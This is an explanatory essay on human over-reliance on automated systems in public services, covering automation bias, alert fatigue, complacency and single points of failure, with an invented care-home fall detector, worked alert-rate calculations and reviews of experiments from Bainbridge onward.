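# Over-reliance on automated systems in public services: single points of failure and ignored alerts

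## What automation bias, alert fatigue and single points of failure are

Over-reliance on an automated system means trusting it further than its accuracy warrants, whether it reports something or reports nothing. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits and control rooms, where computers had taken over the monitoring that pilots and operators used to do themselves. Public services now use automated systems to detect emergencies, rank cases and route calls, and they face the same problem along with two others. Staff who get too many useless alerts may stop responding to the real ones, and a service that relies on one system for a job may have no other way to do it when that system fails.

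An invented care home can illustrate these ideas. (South Australia has trialled automated monitoring in real aged-care homes, which is covered later with the field evidence.) The home has forty residents and two care workers on duty at night. A camera in each bedroom sends pictures to software that checks for falls. When the software detects a fall, the workers' phones buzz and show the room number, and a tap brings up the live picture. When it detects nothing, the phones show a green tick.

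### Commission errors and omission errors

A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. For example, a worker is helping a resident at a washbasin at two in the morning when the phones report a fall in Room 12. She runs to the room without opening the alert's picture, which would show the resident there sitting on her bed beside a blanket that has slid to the floor. Her error leaves the man at the basin standing without help.

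An hour later, the resident of Room 7 slips down on the far side of his bed, outside the camera's view. The worker hears a faint knocking as she passes his door, but she glances at her phone, sees that the tick is still green and walks on. She has made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

Both errors are forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking other available information. Here, the picture was one tap away and the knocking was audible. Relying on the phone would not have been a bias if there had been no picture or sound to check, though it would have been a gamble, perhaps a reasonable one.

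*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that produced both errors. Eighty undergraduates did simulated flying tasks, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that their other instruments were always right.

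The students with the aid still did better over all 100 events. They relied on it too much even though they underrated it, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94. This fits the definition that Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) adopt in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, which treats over-reliance as an action, not a feeling or an attitude. For current AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use much the same definition of automation bias in the *International AI Safety Report*, and add that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for their decisions.

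### Why someone can ignore the alerts and trust the silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is responding when the system gives an alert. Reliance is taking no action when the system is silent, on the assumption that all is well. Each can be right or wrong, depending on whether there is actually a hazard.

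| | Someone has fallen | Nobody has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| The phones report a fall | True alert. A worker who complies helps the resident. | False alert. A worker who complies makes a commission error. |
| The phones show a green tick | Missed fall. A worker who relies on the tick makes an omission error. | Correct silence. A worker who relies on the tick saves a walk. |

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tie the two responses to two different numbers:

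- positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)
- negative predictive value = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + missed falls)

Whether people have reason to comply with a system's alerts depends on the share of alerts that are true, and whether they have reason to rely on its silences depends on the share of silences that are correct. Both shares depend on the base rate, the share of monitored cases in which the event really occurs. As the base rate drops, alerts become less believable and silences more so. For example, nobody falls in most rooms on most nights, so nearly every silence from a fall detector is correct, but even a sensitive detector can produce mostly false alerts. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same point about false alerts in cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*.

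A worker who ignores the buzzing but trusts the tick is being consistent, because she has learnt from experience that the buzzing is usually wrong and the tick usually right. But the tick is usually right mainly because falls are rare, and much less because the software is good at finding them. Even with the camera lens covered, the tick would be right nearly as often.

Meyer proposed that compliance and reliance are independent, with false alerts reducing compliance and missed events reducing reliance. Manzey and colleagues cite some experiments that support this and others in which false alerts also affected reliance. If the latter finding holds in care homes, a worker tired of false alerts might also go back to checking on residents herself, which would be of some benefit.

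### Complacency

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its real error rate warrants. It shows over weeks in how often staff check, whereas automation bias occurs in a single decision, when a worker has both the system's alert or tick and other evidence available. If the cameras miss enough falls to justify a walk past every bed each hour, night staff who have let the round slip to once a shift are complacent, even if nobody has fallen since.

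Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, object that some researchers infer complacency only when an error has followed, which is circular because it defines the behaviour partly by its assumed result. A fairer alternative is to compare how often people check with how often they should, but this requires a figure for how often the system is wrong. A care home that has never counted the falls its cameras miss cannot tell whether its staff are complacent.

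In the research that Merritt and colleagues review, complacency involves people shifting their attention from the automated task to the tasks they must still do by hand, and it may arise only when the two compete. This shift may even be rational when the system is very reliable. Two people with forty residents have plenty to do by hand, so idleness is a poor explanation. Researchers also don't fully separate the terms. Merritt and colleagues count both omission and commission errors among the possible results of complacency.

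### False alerts, useless alerts and alert fatigue

A false alert, or false alarm, reports an event that has not happened, like the one set off by the blanket in Room 12. A true alert can also be unwanted, for example when a worker's phone buzzes to report a fall and she is already kneeling beside the resident. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes false alarms from nuisance alarms. Whether an alarm is false depends on whether the event is real, while whether it is a nuisance depends on how useful the information is to the person who receives it.

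In the cry-wolf effect, people respond to alerts more slowly or less often because earlier ones were false. If a coat on a chair has set off the alert in Room 20 every night for a month, a worker may finish her tea before going to look, or may not go. In alert fatigue, people respond less because of the number of alerts, whether false, repetitive, or true but unimportant. Suppose the home also asks for an alert whenever a resident gets out of bed, and one resident does so fifteen times a night. All fifteen alerts are true, but workers may still start dismissing them, and one day dismiss an alert for a fall as well.

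The two effects need different fixes. More accurate software would help with the coat but not with the restless resident, whose alerts are already accurate; somebody has to decide that most of those need not reach a phone. A service is likely to have both problems at once, and a count of ignored alerts will not separate them. Herdt and colleagues trace much of the excess to designers, who in many fields choose to accept a large number of false alarms to avoid missing a real event.

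How people respond to a false alert also depends on whether they can see what caused it. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, tested 64 drivers in a simulator. In two of the groups, 5 of 17 alarms signalled a real need to act. The other twelve came at random in one group. In the other group, they came when something visible on the road, such as a car parking, explained the warning but didn't require the driver to intervene. The random alarms lowered trust and compliance, while the understandable ones supported both. Judged by whether a collision was imminent, all twelve were false in both groups, so the share of true alerts cannot by itself predict how people will respond. Each group had only 16 drivers, all young adults, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

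### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures in how people use automation, and researchers still use their terms. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. The term does not imply bad intent. Disuse is the neglect of a system that could have helped. They identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and argued that these often arise because nobody considered the base rate when setting the balance between false alarms and misses.

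The night worker makes both mistakes on one shift. She ignores alerts, and she relies too much on their absence. A manager who notices only the ignored alerts will conclude that staff trust the system too little, and may order them to answer every one. That would not help the man behind the bed in Room 7, who triggered no alert.

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a job without properly considering how this will affect the performance of the people who remain. An example is a manager who buys the cameras and then cuts the night shift from three workers to two without asking how two people will check forty rooms. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

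A service can look for signs of automation bias or alert fatigue in its override rate, the share of automated recommendations or alerts that staff reject. The rate is easy to misread because a high one may mean that staff are ignoring a good system or correctly rejecting a bad one's output, and a low one may mean that the system is right or that staff approve whatever appears.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance". They argue that it can reflect a misunderstanding of why people miss things, and so lead to remedies, usually training or new procedures, that don't address some of the causes. Their objection is reasonable, because the worker outside Room 7 may have trusted the tick too much but may also have had three call bells ringing and no colleague on the corridor, which training would not change. The term is safest when used to describe behaviour that still needs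 explaining.

### Single points of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops a service or makes its results wrong. It may be a sensor, a model (here, the trained software that judges the pictures), a supplier, a shared database or the one person who checks the output. Any of these can fail by stopping or by being wrong while appearing to work.

| Component | Stops | Is wrong while it appears to work |
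|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A camera loses power and the phones show a fault. | An open wardrobe door blocks the camera's view and the tick stays green. |
| Model | The software crashes. | After an update, the software misses falls from wheelchairs. |
| Supplier | The supplier's data centre goes offline. | The supplier makes the software less sensitive and tells no one. |
| Shared database | The register of residents will not load. | The register lists Room 7 as empty, so the software discards its pictures. |
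| The one person who checks | The only worker with a phone goes home ill. | She dismisses each alert without opening the picture. |

How far a failure spreads depends on which component fails. A blocked camera leaves one room without monitoring, so it is hardly a single point of failure for the home. A faulty model affects every room, and if the supplier has a hundred customers, it affects a hundred homes on the same night. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this worry about infrastructure, healthcare and public safety, where many organisations may buy the same AI system and share its vulnerabilities. Bengio and colleagues note that wider adoption of AI across sectors has added potential points of failure.

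A system that stops is usually less dangerous than one that is wrong while it appears to work, provided that somebody notices it has stopped. When the care home's phones show a fault, the staff turn to their fallback, which is the way a service continues when its usual system is unavailable or not trusted. Here it might be an hourly round with a torch. But if the software fails to detect a man who has fallen, the staff see the same green tick as when nobody has fallen, and those who rely on it have no reason to start the rounds.

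A back-up helps only if it can survive whatever broke the first component. If the home buys a second set of cameras and runs them over the same wireless network, one dead router disables both sets. This is a common-cause failure, in which a component and its back-up fail for the same reason. Human checks can fail this way too. The home's managers may count the software and the worker as two safeguards, but if the worker relies on the tick, she misses every fall that the software misses, and the home has only one safeguard. Automation bias can therefore create a single point of failure that doesn't appear on any diagram of the equipment.

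### Kinds of evidence

Theorists start from stated error rates and calculate how many alerts will be false and how a sensible person should respond. Their answers are only as accurate as those rates, and people do not always respond as a sensible person would.

Experiments can show cause because researchers control how accurate the system is and hold other conditions steady. But they are less like real work. Skitka's participants were undergraduates, Manzey and colleagues used students in their first experiment, and Lees and Lee gave drivers alarms far more often than a road test had recorded. Field researchers watch real staff over months, but much else in the workplace changes during that time, and the records may omit a fall that neither the software nor the staff noticed. Counts of overridden recommendations show how often officials disagreed with a system, but not who was right.

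Official inquiries can use documents and sworn testimony to reconstruct a failure in great detail. Because they start from a failure, they are a poor guide to how often the same arrangement worked. Tests of remedies come closest to showing a manager what to do, but it matters how each test measures success, because a fall in the number of alerts is much easier to count than a fall in the number of people harmed.

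## What theory predicts about alerts and human checks

Whoever sets up an alert system must choose how much evidence should trigger an alert. Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, describes the effects of that choice. In the care home, imagine that the software scores every picture for its resemblance to a fall. Falls usually score higher than ordinary scenes, but a blanket on the floor can outscore a resident slumped against a wardrobe. Because the scores overlap, no threshold separates all the falls from all the ordinary scenes. Lowering the threshold catches more falls but produces more false alerts, and raising it does the reverse.

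Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, use the theory's two standard measures. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the average score of real events and the average score of everything else, in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the threshold. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, then:

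- d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alert rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Better software has a higher d′. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged but reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. In safety work, designers usually set the threshold very low, which Wiczorek and Meyer call the fail-safe approach.

Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the same measures work for a person, a machine or the two together. But standard signal detection theory assumes that every case either is an event or is not, and some cases are hard to classify, such as a resident who lowers herself to the carpet to look for a slipper. Their fuzzy version lets such a case count partly as an event and partly as a non-event.

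### How many alerts are true

Suppose the company that supplies the cameras also runs a monitoring centre for fifty homes of the same size. In a ten-hour night its software covers 2,000 rooms, which makes 20,000 room-hours, and in twenty of those hours a resident falls. The software detects 90 per cent of the falls and gives a false alert in 1 per cent of the hours without one. That makes 18 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of alerts are true. These are invented figures, but the calculation is the same for any detector:

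- positive predictive value = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

In this formula, s is the detection rate, b the base rate and f the false-alert rate. The base rate here is one in a thousand, so for each case that could produce a true alert, 999 could produce a false one.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| Software detects every fall | 20 | 200 | 9% |
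| False-alert rate halves, to 0.5% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Base rate rises tenfold, to 1% | 180 | 198 | 48% |
| False-alert rate halves and base rate rises tenfold | 180 | 99 | 65% |

Perfect detection would hardly improve the share of alerts that are true. Halving the false-alert rate would nearly double that share, and a tenfold rise in the base rate would multiply it by almost six. A service can raise the base rate by choosing whom to monitor. If all twenty falls happened to the 200 frailest residents and the centre monitored only their rooms, it would get 18 true alerts and about 20 false ones. But a resident outside that group could fall with no camera monitoring the room.

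Better software could halve the false-alert rate without missing any more falls. If the supplier only raises the threshold, the bell curves imply that the centre would lose about one of its 18 true alerts. A much stricter threshold, with a false-alert rate of 0.1 per cent, would give 34 alerts and catch 14 falls. A looser one, at 5 per cent, would catch 19 or 20 falls and raise about 1,000 false alerts.

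A high share of true alerts in a test can therefore be a poor guide to the share in real use. Wiczorek and Meyer gave students a quality-control task in which half of the products were faulty, and 90 per cent of the alerts from their better system were true. That system had a d′ of 2.6, much worse than the invented fall detector's d′ of about 3.6. If the monitoring centre used the students' system with the same threshold, fewer than one alert in a hundred would be true. A supplier who demonstrates a fall detector with an actor who falls every other minute would also get a much higher share of true alerts than the centre would.

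### When an alert is worth answering

Staff should answer an alert if the chance that it is true, multiplied by the benefit of responding to a true one, exceeds the value of the time a check takes. When 8 per cent of alerts are true, the benefit must be more than about 12 times that value. If a check takes six minutes, finding a fallen resident now instead of on the next round would have to be worth about 73 minutes of a worker's time. Most people would put it far higher, so it would be a mistake to ignore these alerts merely because 92 per cent are false.

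*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a story on an online forum, illustrates that mistake. The boy warns of a small chance of a wolf, and some villagers treat each night without one as proof that he was wrong. He objects that he claimed only a small chance, and that a false alarm does much less harm than a missed wolf.

The rule allows a worker to leave some alerts unanswered. Answering helps little if a colleague is about to pass the room anyway, and even less if the worker already knows what has happened, since an alarm carries less information the more closely the operator has been watching (Herdt and colleagues). Answering also has a serious downside if the worker must leave a man standing at a washbasin. And 8 per cent is only an average. In a room where a coat on a chair sets off the alert every night, the chance of a real fall may be close to zero, so a worker who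 skips that room and runs to another may be applying the rule correctly.

Weather forecasters use the same rule, which they call the cost-loss problem, to decide when a warning is worthwhile. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, changed one assumption by making the share of people who comply depend on the threshold for issuing a warning. A lower threshold brings more false alarms, so fewer people comply, and it may therefore save fewer lives. Suppose a lower threshold raises the false-alert rate at the centre from 0.5 to 1 per cent, and the share of alerts that staff answer drops from 90 to 60 per cent. The software then flags 18 falls instead of 17, but staff reach about 11 instead of about 15. These response rates are made up, and the result depends on them. The experiments covered later examine how much false alarms change people's responses.

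### Too many alerts for the staff

Now suppose the centre has one operator, who needs about six minutes to ring a home and wait while somebody looks in the room. Working a ten-hour night without a break, she can answer 100 of the 218 alerts. If the alerts are unranked, those 100 include, on average, about eight of the 18 true ones. The service then catches about 41 per cent of falls, although the supplier could truthfully advertise that the detector catches 90 per cent.

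The order in which the operator answers the alerts matters a lot. If the software showed her its scores and she answered the 100 highest-scoring alerts, she would reach about 17 of the 20 falls, under the bell-curve assumption. Raising the threshold until the software produced only about 100 alerts would have the same effect. Answering every alert would take about 22 hours of work, so adding one operator would not quite be enough.

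Whether a worker's unanswered alerts reflect a bias depends on what she was doing instead. If she spent every minute on other alerts or on work at least as valuable, the problem is a lack of capacity, and telling her to be more vigilant would not help. If she had time to check an alert that was worth checking and still ignored it, she underestimated it, perhaps because of the cry-wolf effect. (This would not be automation bias, because she is rejecting the system's output.) A manager could compare busy nights with quiet ones, because the missed alerts should persist on quiet nights if the cause is distrust but not if it is a lack of capacity. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who has had to skip alerts for months may keep skipping them when she no longer needs to.

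Theory cannot be used to predict whether people more often rely on alerts too much or too little. Wiczorek and Meyer report that most studies find people use alarm systems too little, and that the person and the system together perform worse than the system would alone. A service concerned about over-reliance should not assume that its staff trust every alert.

### What a human check adds

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, describe the person behind an automated alarm as an "alerted monitor". In signal detection terms, that person, like the alarm, has a threshold for acting. An alert gives them reason to act on weaker evidence of their own, and silence gives them reason to require stronger evidence. Wiczorek and Meyer measure compliance by how far an alert lowers this threshold, and reliance by how far silence raises it. Some reliance is sensible, because in the monitoring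 centre the alarm misses a fall in only about one silence in 10,000.

Managers may still expect the human check to work as though the software were not there. Suppose a tool misses 5 per cent of real cases and a person misses 10 per cent. If the person examines every case independently, both will miss only 0.5 per cent of real cases (0.05 × 0.10).

Suppose instead that 80 per cent of the time the person looks only at the cases the tool has flagged. The person then independently checks only 20 per cent of the cases the tool misses. The pair's miss rate is 0.05 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10), or 4.1 per cent, about eight times the promised figure. That is still lower than the person's miss rate alone (10 per cent) and slightly lower than the tool's (5 per cent). But the person catches only 18 per cent of the tool's misses, rather than the 90 per cent the service was counting on.

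This calculation assumes that a case gets attention if either the tool or the person notices it. Many services instead ask a person to confirm each flagged case before anyone acts. If that person reviews only flagged cases and wrongly dismisses 10 per cent of the true alerts, the pair misses 14.5 per cent of cases, more than either would miss alone. In return, the service acts on fewer false alerts. The phrase "a human checks the output" can describe either arrangement.

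An independent check also does not guarantee independent errors. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses a similar calculation to argue for human-AI pairs. If a person catches 80 per cent of hazards and an AI system 70 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, the pair misses only 6 per cent. The gain depends on the errors being at most weakly correlated. If a dark room hides a resident from both the camera and the worker looking at its picture, which is another common-cause failure, multiplying their miss rates understates how often both miss a hazard. In the earlier example, the true joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero, if the person and the tool never missed the same case, to 5 per cent, if the person missed everything that the tool did.

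In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and colleagues (2007) report that Sorkin and Woods showed a person with an alarm can outperform the same person without one only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

### How much checking is worth doing

Checking everything would also waste time if the tool made few enough errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long someone should spend checking an AI-written draft, and the same reasoning would apply to a caseworker reading an automated case summary. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to undo if it is missed. Checking is worthwhile only if the tool makes an error in more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85 per cent, of drafts.

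Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the tool's error rate. It is about 12 minutes for a tool that is wrong in 10 per cent of drafts and about nine minutes for one that is wrong in 5 per cent. A worker who knows the true error rate therefore checks less as the tool improves, and errors keep getting through at 0.85 per cent. A better tool makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact balance depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, and it holds only roughly if they stop at the first one they find.

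Checking less is therefore not proof of over-reliance, which in this model comes from a mistaken belief about the error rate. If a tool is wrong in more than about 8.5 per cent of drafts, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes a draft, but the overall loss is about 33 minutes once someone has undone the extra errors. Trusting such a tool too little is safer, because thinking errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only about seven minutes.

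A service needs good evidence before it stops checking altogether. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 per cent, it would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. Lijo's only experiment used an AI system as the reviewer, so it cannot show whether people behave this way.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a rational worker who chooses how much to delegate and how hard to verify, with each extra bit of effort catching fewer additional errors. Lijo remarks that the consequences of an error that gets through often fall on someone else. If a caseworker has forty files to close by Friday and the claimant suffers the consequences of a mistake, a quick glance may be rational for the caseworker but wrong for the service.

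### How dependence grows

Less checking now can make checking harder later. The process has four steps:

1. The system is usually right. In *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how people check an AI assistant, each correct verdict raises their estimate of its reliability and each error they meet lowers it.
2. People check less. In the same model, they become less likely to check as the assistant seems more reliable and as checking takes more effort, and more likely if they are confident in their own judgement. In the care home, the hourly round becomes a round every three hours, and then a round only when the phones show a fault.
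3. Skills and records lapse. New workers never learn which residents tend to get up at four in the morning. The night log used to have an entry for each room, and now it is a copy of the software's output.
4. The home has no second source. If a daughter asks how long her father lay on the floor, the only record is the one made by the software that missed him. If the cameras fail, nobody on duty has ever done the round.

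The care home may go through these steps faster than the model implies. In *Verification Learning Theory*, people find out after each verdict whether it was correct. A worker who trusts a green tick usually doesn't find out, because a resident who falls and gets back into bed may never mention it. If the resident says nothing, the worker counts the wrong tick as another correct one. The less she checks, the fewer errors she discovers, and the more reliable the system seems.

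Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show that an organisation can become dependent even if its managers see what is coming. In their model, staff and an automated checker both look for errors, staff lose skill without practice, and practice costs money. The better the checker, the less an extra unit of human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. They simulated three organisations, each with a different checker, and then took the checker away:

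| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation, and real organisations may not match them. The simulated managers who keep no practice have counted all of the harm from undetected errors and still find this policy the cheapest on average. An ambulance service may instead aim for an acceptable response on its worst night. Requiring an organisation to detect at least half of errors during any failure would add about 15 per cent to its costs if it had the best checker, and nothing if it had either of the other two.

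The reserve can weaken further when an organisation has less incentive to catch errors because it bears only part of the harm. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30 per cent of the harm detects 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent for one that bears all of it.

Retraining staff after a failure comes too late for the first few decisions. If people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to take effect, they need to start with about 37 per cent more skill than the task requires. Lowering the threshold for raising an alarm is a quicker response. When the organisation with the best checker loses it, accepting false alarms in 20 per cent of sound cases instead of 5 per cent raises detection from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, but creates much more work.

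The argument assumes that human skill and the checker are substitutes. Gan and Gan acknowledge that some tools make expert judgement more valuable, and that simulations or exercises might replace lost practice. A later section covers evidence from studies of doctors and pilots on whether skills fade.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Much of this reasoning goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that a more advanced control system may make the human contribution more crucial while leaving people less able to make it.

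Bainbridge's argument starts with designers who think the operator is unreliable and try to remove him. They automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge criticizes this as the classic approach to design, but automation doesn't require it, and part of her paper covers alternatives in which the computer supports a person who remains in charge.

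Bainbridge argues that skill fades without use, so an operator who was once experienced may no longer be after years of watching a screen. People recall knowledge better if they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual is wrong, which calls for more skill than ordinary work. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that background. How far this applies to public services depends on how much practice the job takes. Deciding over the telephone which of two callers should get the only free ambulance takes a great deal, while seeing from a picture that someone is on the floor takes little.

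Even a skilled operator needs to know what is currently happening. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over at once has to act on very little information. This is a serious problem in an emergency control room whose dispatch system has just crashed with thirty ambulances on the road, but much less so for a benefit claim, which can wait while an official reads the file.

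Her strongest claim is about attention. Citing Mackworth's experiments of 1950, she writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. Monitoring must therefore be left to an alarm, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter about military teams, more cautiously describes people as poorly suited to monitoring for infrequent signals, particularly after disrupted sleep, which is relevant to night-shift workers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports more recent research finding that monitoring of rarely failing systems gets worse over time. Her claim that sustained attention is impossible may be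 too strong, but the direction of the effect seems well supported.

Finally, Bainbridge points out that the organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work, which she calls "an impossible task". This is the weakest part of her argument, because someone who misses 10 per cent of cases can still catch most of the errors of a tool that misses 5 per cent, if they miss different cases. Checking can also be easier than doing the job. A person can see that an ambulance is heading for the wrong town without recalculating the route. Bainbridge accepts that a person can judge whether the computer's decisions are broadly acceptable. Her objection is stronger when the checker cannot see the right answer, as when an official must approve a score for a child's risk of harm over the next two years.

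She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Her suggestions include a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and systems whose failures are obvious. She advises against staging extra computer failures to keep people alert, because people would then stop trusting the system. She also mentions a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching the process to manual, so not all operators drift into dependence. She notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work, so her argument applies most strongly where alarms are rare.

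Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, use case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persist. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little direction. They argue that supervising these agents weakens the skills needed to do it, and that hurried approvals may make the problem worse if developers use them to train the next version.

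Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learnt to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the task is under way. This difference is real, but part of their evidence for lasting harm comes from users' self-reports, which cannot establish how much ability people have lost. Another objection is that better explanations would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people seldom study explanations closely and may trust a system more merely because it offers one.

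*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that AI systems will become accurate enough to need little checking. People are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors, so a more accurate system can be harder to check. The volume of work may also grow faster than accuracy improves. If AI tools triple the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves its error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half. This second reason applies only if the agency reviews the extra applications, but it may have no choice.

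Governments have nonetheless relied heavily on human checks. Green's 2022 survey covered 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports his conclusion that people largely cannot do what these policies ask, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems and create a false sense of security. The joint-miss example supports a slightly milder view, since even an official who usually looks only at flagged cases catches some of what the tool misses. The false security comes from claiming the 0.5 per cent miss rate of an independent check when the real rate is nearer 4 per cent.

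## Experiments on people who rely too much on automated advice

To show over-reliance, an experimenter needs to know when the system was wrong, or what people would have decided without it. Measuring how often people checked the system is not enough, because it can be sensible to check a good system less often. Experiments vary a good deal in how well they meet this requirement, which explains some of the disagreement among them.

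### Two early flight-simulator experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine stayed constant were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine switched.

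One of the fixed routines had low reliability, so consistent performance, and not just accuracy, may make people less watchful. For example, care workers using a fall detector that misses the same share of falls every night would see no bad spell that might make them wary. But the experiment compared two kinds of automation, so it cannot show how the same people would have done without any.

Parasuraman and colleagues also had people monitor the system with no other task, and these people caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. People could evidently see the failures, but missed them when they also had to steer an aircraft. This is slightly at odds with Bainbridge's claim that nobody can keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour, although the half-hour sessions barely reached that limit. A manager who tests a fall detector by asking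 one worker to do nothing but watch the screen will probably overestimate how well staff will catch its failures during normal work.

In an experiment with eighty students that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, one group worked without automation. That group missed hardly any of the events that the aid failed to announce to the other students, so the events were easy to notice. The gap between the two groups is therefore about as direct a measure of automation bias as an experiment can give. The experiment had no such comparison for the aid's wrong instructions, because the unaided students received no instructions. The evidence of bias there is that students who followed the wrong instructions could have found the right answer on other instruments, which they knew to be reliable. Trained pilots, though, might have looked at those instruments more often.

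### The attention account

Researchers had tended to treat automation bias as a shortcut in weighing evidence, like other decision biases. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey argued in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that it also depends on attention, which is why it overlaps with complacency. People whose attention has moved to their other work may not take in evidence that contradicts the system, even if it is on the screen or within earshot. This could cause both omission and commission errors.

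This fits the 1993 experiment well, because people had trouble noticing the failures only when they had other work to do. It would also explain why the worker outside Room 7 can hear knocking and walk on. Parasuraman and Manzey add that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The last claim is very strong. Skitka's students illustrate it, because the experimenters had told them which instruments to believe, but better instructions than those tried by 2010 might still work.

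Inattention has more trouble explaining why people make these errors when they have only one task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found automation bias in such settings and identified the difficulty of verifying the system's output as a possible cause. A person who looks closely at a picture and accepts a wrong reading of it may still have paid it too little attention, but unless the experimenter measures attention separately, for example by tracking where people look, that explanation would fit any result.

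### Why agreement with a tool is not enough

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. This is a poor measure by itself. Suppose two officials each review 100 cases with a tool that is right in 90 of them:

| | Agrees when the tool is right | Agrees when the tool is wrong | Total agreement | Mistakes |
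|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Second official | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 20 |

The second official accepts every wrong recommendation and rejects ten right ones, yet has the same agreement rate as a colleague who makes no mistakes. An agency that logs only agreement could not tell the two apart. The parole experiment also reports participants' accuracy, which would distinguish them.

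Agreeing more often with automated advice can make people's decisions more accurate. In *Evidence Is All You Need* (2024), medical students and emergency-medicine residents chose scans for simulated patients. For a random half of each participant's cases, they also saw a recommendation from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model. The recommendations raised agreement with the model by about 14 percentage points and accuracy by about 8.

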